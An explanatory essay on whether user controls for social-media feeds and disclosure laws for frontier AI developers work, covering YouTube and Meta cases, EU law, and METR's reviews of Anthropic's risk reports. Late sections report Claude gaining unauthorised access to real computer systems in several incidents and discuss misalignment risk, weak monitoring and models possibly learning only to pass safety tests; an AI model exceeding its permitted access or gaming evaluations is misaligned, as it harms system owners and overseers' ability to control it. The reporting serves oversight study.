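People seem to value even a little control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to predict pupils' scores on a standardised test and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points. Being allowed to adjust the forecasts also made participants' predictions more accurate. In a second study, nearly as many people chose the model with a two-point limit on adjustments as with a ten-point limit.

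This is encouraging for anyone with an accurate model that people refuse to use. It is less reassuring about social media, because a platform might satisfy its users with a control that does very little. König cites research in which even placebo controls made users more satisfied. To find out whether a control works, someone has to measure what happens after people use it.

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, did this for YouTube in 2022. Its 22,722 volunteers installed a browser plug-in that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed* explains that pressing it sent YouTube a different signal depending on the volunteer's group, and in a control group it sent nothing. Research assistants and a machine-learning model then judged whether later recommendations resembled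 the videos people had rejected. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the share of these unwanted recommendations that each signal prevented:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

For every 100 unwanted videos that a person in the control group received, a person whose button sent "Not interested" received 89. One volunteer rejected a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch, and months later was still getting videos about people who had eaten laxative brownies or drunk a snow globe.

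YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not filter out whole topics. That is reasonable for "Not interested", since a person may dislike one video without wanting to lose every similar one. But Mozilla also surveyed 2,758 people and found that they didn't know what the buttons did and used them by trial and error. The percentages describe YouTube in 2022, and the buttons may work better or worse now.

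Newer evidence about TikTok is less exact. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok's auditor could not confirm that the settings worked because it lacked the evidence to assess all the changes the company had made to its recommender systems. The European Commission's preliminary findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes" also suggest that the platform gives less weight to a request to see less of something than to viewing time. Such requests can strongly affect ranking, though, since Twitter's 2023 weights counted "not interested" heavily against a post.

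*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) proposes a control with a measurable effect. The user chooses how much unwanted content to remove, and the program sets a cut-off that achieves this reduction on average across users. Because the reduction is an average, one person who asks for a 50 per cent cut might get 70 per cent and another 30, and the method does affect people who report a lot of content differently from those who report little. The method also assumes that people's dislikes stay the same. Researchers would need platforms' data to check the method on a live service.

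### The right to a feed without profiling

EU law makes some of these controls compulsory. Under Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that offers several ways of ordering its content must let users choose between them and change that choice at any time. The control must be easy to reach from the part of the service where the content is ordered. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Snap, for example, lets EU users opt out of personalisation in two sections of Snapchat. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) argues that this requirement also covers personalised adverts, because recommender systems select those too. But Article 38 does not require platforms to make the non-profiled option good or to make it the default.

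Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over these articles in September 2025. Facebook and Instagram had feeds without profiling, but users struggled to find them. The apps also switched back to the profiled feed whenever someone started a new session or moved to another section. On 2 October, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that moving between sections of an app is not a decision to be profiled again, and that making people repeat the choice leads to "choice fatigue" (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*). The court gave Meta two weeks to preserve Dutch users' choices and make the option easy to reach.

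Meta said it would need six to twelve months to comply. It also argued that the order should lapse after the Dutch election on 29 October, although by its own estimate it could not have complied by then. An appeal court suspended the order until the end of December, so the old design was still in place when people voted. Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, but roughly 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

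By the appeal hearing, Meta had stopped contesting the finding that it broke the law, though it planned to dispute it later in full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach that limit after 100 days of noncompliance. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million.

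The campaigners did not win on every point. They objected that Instagram's iPhone app hid the choice behind a small arrow next to the words "For You", but the court thought users would recognise a drop-down menu. They also complained that the feed without profiling lacked essential functions, but the court did not decide that point because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. A platform could therefore respect a user's choice of feed and still make that feed inconvenient.

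Checking whether Meta had obeyed the court order took months. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) recounts that Meta often showed different groups of users different versions of the same screen. When testers saw the wrong version, they could not tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order. With help from users, lawyers and technical experts, Bits of Freedom concluded in August that Meta now seems to comply. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review how the lower courts applied the law but will not re-examine the facts.

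The orders protect only Dutch users. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, and other organisations filed a similar complaint with the Irish regulator on behalf of a user in Ireland. According to Fabbri, the Commission has still not published guidance on what Article 27 requires platforms to build.

### How many people switch

Few figures exist on how many people choose a feed without profiling. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for contractors to find out how often users do so. About 20 per cent of 6,217 people surveyed in six countries said they would opt out of personalised recommendations, but survey answers do not always match behaviour. The best figure on behaviour comes from X in 2023, where 24 per cent of a sample of active American users had the chronological feed and 76 per cent had the algorithmic one, which was the default. X displayed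 the two as neighbouring tabs, so the chronological share may be higher there than on services that hide the option.

Documents from American lawsuits suggest that default settings matter a great deal. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports TikTok's internal figures for 2024. Between 77 and 91 per cent of users had reminders about their daily screen time, which TikTok switches on for everyone. About 1.5 per cent had screen-time breaks, and at most 1.8 per cent had sleep reminders. Meta correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not turn on an optional reminder to take a break.

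Low use may not mean that people are content. In TikTok's own research, between 20 and 59 per cent of users wanted more tools for managing their time, but only 37 per cent knew about the existing ones. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to adjust the settings. TikTok's managers also limited in advance how well the tools could work. They would accept a fall of at most 5 per cent in the time that minors and heavy users spent on the app, which is 12 minutes a day for a teenager who watches for four hours.

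The plaintiffs chose much of this material, and the companies say they have not yet had a full chance to answer it. But the companies could publish their own numbers. TikTok told the EU that 2,619,937 users there had filtered keywords or hashtags, but did not show whether the filters worked. Snap did not disclose how many families use its main parental-control tool, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* (2026).

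If most people keep the default setting, the choice of default affects far more of them than the option to change it. Lawmakers could require platforms to start everyone on the feed without profiling, or to make each new user choose a feed before seeing any posts. Some people would lose recommendations they enjoy, but they could get them back by changing the setting.

### Switching the algorithm off on X

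Even people who switch off the algorithm may not undo the effects it has already had. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023 in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some participants had to change feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. They did not need X's permission, because any user could switch feeds.

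Among people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several current issues. About 25 per cent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not switch. They also had less favourable views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Among people who had started with the algorithmic feed, switching it off made no significant difference to any of the political attitudes measured.

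The accounts people follow may explain this. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists, and users who were new to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so these activists would still appear in it after a user switched the algorithm off. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' chronological feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had moved to the algorithm than for those who had never left the chronological feed.

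The experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Participants had also chosen their original feeds, and those who had picked the chronological one may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other side. X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so the direction of the effect may have changed.

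The switch did change what people saw. Posts from news organisations made up about 27 per cent of the chronological feeds and 11 per cent of the algorithmic ones. A user can therefore get more news with one tap, but to escape the algorithm's influence she may also have to review the accounts she follows and work out how she came to follow each one.

### The work of configuring a feed

König's main objection is that control is demanding for users. To set a slider for diversity or recency, a user has to work out what she values and express it in quantities the system can use. She might know that her feed makes her miserable without knowing whether the cause is the subject matter, the tone or the time of day she reads it. König also worries that people will learn to see themselves as a set of measurements, as the platforms already do. The settings can also reveal private information. If a woman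 blocks every video about dieting because she has had an eating disorder, she gives the company a strong hint about her health.

The necessary skill is also unevenly spread. König cites research linking people's awareness of algorithms to their social background. The X experiment fits this, since 63 per cent of those who had chosen the chronological feed had a college education, compared with 56 per cent of the rest.

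Feeds built by others would reduce the work. A biologist who wants new papers can choose Paper Skygest without setting any weights, much as she might subscribe to a journal because she trusts its editors. She would still have to find a good feed and notice if it got worse.

### Harms that a setting does not reach

The American advocacy group Public Knowledge objects that a feed's settings control only one of many algorithms. Others detect copyrighted material, enforce the platform's rules and determine who sees which advert. *Recommended Selves* (2026) likewise distinguishes the algorithms that fill a feed from those that deliver targeted adverts or suggest friends. Users cannot have a say in all of them. If people could switch off the algorithm that detects banned posts, for instance, the ban would have little effect.

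Some of these systems harm people who have no setting they can change to prevent it. Public Knowledge gives the example of an algorithm that shows job and housing adverts mainly to white people. A black jobseeker who is never shown an advert cannot respond to it with a control such as "not interested". Black and LGBT video-makers have also accused YouTube of unfairly cutting off their advertising income, which their viewers could not restore by adjusting their own feeds.

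A user's choice can also hurt other people. A man who enjoys a feed full of false rumours about immigrants has no reason to change it, but his neighbours may suffer if he acts on them. Public Knowledge therefore compares harmful algorithms to defective products, which the manufacturer has to fix. The European Commission took a similar line in February 2026, when it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that TikTok must "change the design of their service", according to SpaceDaily. The Commission's suggestions included effective screen-time breaks and changes to the endless feed and the recommender system.

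None of this justifies removing the controls, and Public Knowledge does not want to remove them. A viewer who can get rid of diet videos today is better off than one who must wait for the Commission to finish its case. The danger is that lawmakers may accept settings as a substitute for rules. Public Knowledge compares this to American privacy law, which for years relied on people to read privacy policies before deciding whether to use a website.

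### People whom the algorithm judges

König limits his argument to systems that provide a service to the person using them. In lending or criminal justice, the user is the bank or the court, and the person being scored has no settings to adjust. Giving her settings would make little sense, because every loan applicant would choose the one that approved her loan. She can only try to improve her score. König cites a study of people who deliberately produced the kinds of data they thought would raise their credit scores.

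People can influence decisions about themselves by appealing. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can generally give their side, contest the result and have a person review it. They do not need to understand the model to do this, although an explanation helps them know what to dispute. For example, if a bank has confused an applicant with someone else who has the same name, a reviewer can check the applicant's passport, which the model never saw.

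Companies could once get around this right because a credit agency could say it only calculated a score, while the bank could say its staff made the decision. In a case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The rule still does not apply when a bank genuinely weighs other evidence.

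The DSA provides a similar remedy for people whose posts or accounts a platform restricts. Under Article 20, they can complain free of charge about a removal, a suspension or the loss of advertising income, and the platform must not leave the decision entirely to software. This would help people who make YouTube videos more than any setting on a viewer's feed. But KPMG lists complaint handling among the duties with the most negative conclusions in the second round of audits.

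A human reviewer may simply agree with the computer. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. How an organisation arranges the review can make a difference. In the experiments with New York flats, seeing the model's formula did not mislead people who made their own estimate before seeing the model's. A bank could have its reviewer assess the application before she learns the score. She also needs enough time, access to the evidence and the authority to overrule the model without having to give more justification than she would for agreeing with it.

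Even a perfect appeals process helps only the people who appeal. Suppose a bank wrongly refuses loans to 500 people in a year and one in twenty of them appeals. If the reviewers correct every mistake they see, 25 people get their loans and 475 do not. The bank could help the others by using successful appeals to look for errors in its model. If most of the 25 had recently moved house, it could recheck the other applicants it refused who had also moved recently.

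For people on benefits, whether payments continue during an appeal can matter as much as the result. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, because someone with no other income cannot wait months to be proved right. A welfare office that uses an algorithm to flag suspected fraud could follow the same principle and keep paying until a human has heard the case.

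A reviewer also has to apply the organisation's rules, which may themselves be the problem. Parents in the Dutch childcare scandal could appeal to the courts, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax office's position that a family must repay the entire benefit if it could not prove it had paid its full share of the childcare costs. Even a judge who examined a case carefully could therefore leave the family with the whole debt.

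## Is disclosure enough for frontier AI models that help build their successors?

Parents in the Dutch scandal had a decision they could appeal, but someone killed by a weapon that a stranger designed with an AI model can't appeal anything, so any protection has to come before the harm. California, New York and Illinois have written rules for the developers of frontier AI models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and all three states rely mainly on disclosure. These models have begun to do a good part of the research behind the next generation, so a model described in a company's safety report may already be helping to build a successor that will make the report outdated.

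### Why lawmakers chose disclosure

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similarly serious harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended more transparency, backed by outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. That September Newsom signed a new bill along those lines, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026.

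SB 53's main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The framework has to cover models that the company uses only internally, which can speed up its research long before anyone outside can try them. The company must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that internal use.

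New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, and from 2028 it will also require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the audit requirement as a first for any state.

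Disclosure is attractive when nobody knows which rules to write. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish results from tests of their models' behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Most of the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks the field needs much more published evidence before it can agree on standards.

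She expects that evidence to let rival companies copy each other's precautions, which they struggle to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from speed, could join the argument about how much risk is acceptable, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. By contrast, rules written too early can become outdated. A state that had ordered developers in 2024 to check their models' written reasoning for signs of trouble would now be relying on evidence that the UK's AI Security Institute has found to be getting weaker.

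Under a disclosure rule, a company can report a danger and continue the work that creates it. When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the bill banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's SB 53. California can fine a company for breaking its safety framework, but the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, lists a new threshold for automated AI research among the recent changes to the company's safety policy.

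SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company its main duties cover. A developer could announce that its new model had a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that its framework allowed this risk, then release the model without breaking SB 53, although victims might sue under other laws. Uncertainty about which safety tests work is a good reason to leave particular tests out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to let each company decide how much risk it may impose on everyone else.

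### What companies disclosed before the laws

Until these laws, American developers disclosed mostly what they chose to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. These cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and labour; the model itself, including its abilities and risks; and what happens after release, such as who uses it and how it affects the economy. The average score was just under 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

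Part of the fall since 2024 comes from how Wan and colleagues measured transparency. They replaced many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, and firms that prepare their own transparency reports score considerably higher. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its computing and energy use in 2024 and stopped in 2025. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta 29, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost six or fewer.

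Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, so readers could not rule out that a model had been trained on some of the answers. The index also measures only disclosure, so a company that candidly described a weak safety programme could score higher than one that did not disclose a good one.

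### Measuring how much faster research has become

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it measures who does the work, which may not show how much faster the work goes. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without the next model arriving any sooner if people spent all the time they saved on checking its results.

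METR tried to measure how much AI R&D had sped up at Anthropic and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Unlike the firms that audit online platforms, they took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

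They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is less solid than the interval suggests. Reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's two possible explanations for that gap, as Bot Mutiny reports, are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to score, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building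 AI* that the result may not carry over to messier work, where answers can't simply be marked right or wrong.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has exactly doubled, METR's estimate implies that it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

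Much of this is invisible from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone who looks only at released models could argue that there was one jump, with the model called Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.) That argument fails once the models Anthropic has kept for itself are included. A law that required companies to describe only the models they sell would therefore leave out the best evidence of acceleration, which makes SB 53's attention to internal use more valuable than it might look.

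### How quickly a safety report goes out of date

Suppose a safety report remains a fair guide to a company's models until they have improved by as much as they used to in a year. If the models improve at twice the old pace, the report lasts six months instead of 12, and at three times the pace it lasts four. The company has not hidden or misstated anything, but its readers have at most half as long to use what they learned.

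Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the July date. If Anthropic was moving at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in that time as it previously would have in more than seven months. The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but by the time the public could read it, those models were no longer the main concern.

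Illinois's yearly audits will have the same weakness. If the pace of progress doubles, an auditor who returns after 12 months will find models that have advanced as much as they once did in two years. Approving changes in advance, as the FDA does for medical software, would not help much either, because nobody can list beforehand what a more capable general-purpose model will be able to do. Lawmakers could instead tie new assessments to progress, for example by requiring one whenever the benchmark scores of a company's models rise by a set amount, or before its staff start using a new model for research.

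How long a conclusion holds also depends on the reasons for it. In October, METR published another review, this time of what the August report said about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. An argument based on limited capability stops holding as models improve, and a researcher who speeds up the next model, whether a person or Claude, makes that happen sooner.

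Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages from it, but did neither.

### What Anthropic showed METR and withheld from the public

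Anthropic gave METR much more information for the November assessment: data on training methods and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz points out that the redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as steps in research that AI cannot yet speed up. These bottlenecks partly determine whether progress will keep accelerating. METR observed none that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but readers cannot check this finding because the analysis is redacted.

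Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. A detailed account of how one company doubled its pace could help its competitors do the same, leaving everyone even less time to prepare. Disclosing a bank's lending formula carries no comparable danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a given omission.

METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing. The hidden material might not settle the matter, since much of it could plausibly be explained in several ways and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

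Cotra argues that an evaluator's report should let readers form their own view of the evidence. She thinks METR came close to this in August 2026, when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. A careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can, she writes, but this is not true of the assessment of Anthropic.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

One dispute shows what a confidential reader can contribute. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

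Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

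The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers who knew the threshold was two could not easily tell from it how close the company was. METR thinks the July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who neither worked on the assessment nor saw the unredacted version, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the line for dramatic acceleration.

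Anthropic had by then told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's assessment had come out five days earlier, but the dates alone do not show that the assessment changed the company's mind.

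METR (2026) had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, finding in a May review that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used models, and METR objected to the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions. It added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. Readers of the February report could have spotted some of these flaws, but they could not have discovered the doubts in the private August version.

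### Access on the company's terms

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine that material and publish their reasoned conclusions.

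In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no power that Anthropic cannot take away. He also doubts METR's independence because, as METR itself discloses, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. That comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

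METR needs good relations with companies to do its work, and it acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, that this influenced the design. For instance, it let participants withdraw silently, which may persuade a nervous company to take part but also means the public might never learn which company backed out after seeing where the evaluation was heading. METR noted in the published report when redactions mattered to its conclusions about risk, but it had to judge for itself which ones did, and some details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

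Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

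Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because neither the messages nor the investigation is public. The effect on other employees may be the same either way. The three researchers wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who is unsure what she may tell an evaluator has good reason to say less, even if OpenAI acted properly.

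California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to deal with it. It doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so it may not reassure an employee who wants to talk to one. Lawmakers could extend the protection to reports made to evaluators the company has invited in, and could require companies to write down in advance what staff may discuss with them.

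### What evaluators add, and what they cannot do

Even preparing material for an outside reader can reveal a problem. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were set up wrongly. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

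A public safety report would not have had this effect, because the company would have written it from the same incomplete search. Confidential access can also reveal that the company's private view is less certain than its public one, as the August report shows. In the October review, examples missing from the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. These are good reasons to have evaluators inside every frontier developer, preferably with a legal right to be there.

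An evaluator with an employee's access can learn at most what the employees know. Those employees do not know what algorithm their model has learned, and interpretability research has not yet uncovered it. Irene Solaiman, the policy head of Hugging Face, makes the related point that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

Evaluators also cannot make a company act. OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September 2026 that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety, as Cotra notes, but they made that decision voluntarily and can reverse it on their own. She thinks durable safety will require common standards enforced across the whole industry, including internationally. In Amsterdam, a named official stopped Smart Check when it failed its pilot. METR has no such power over Claude, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone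 in government that power.
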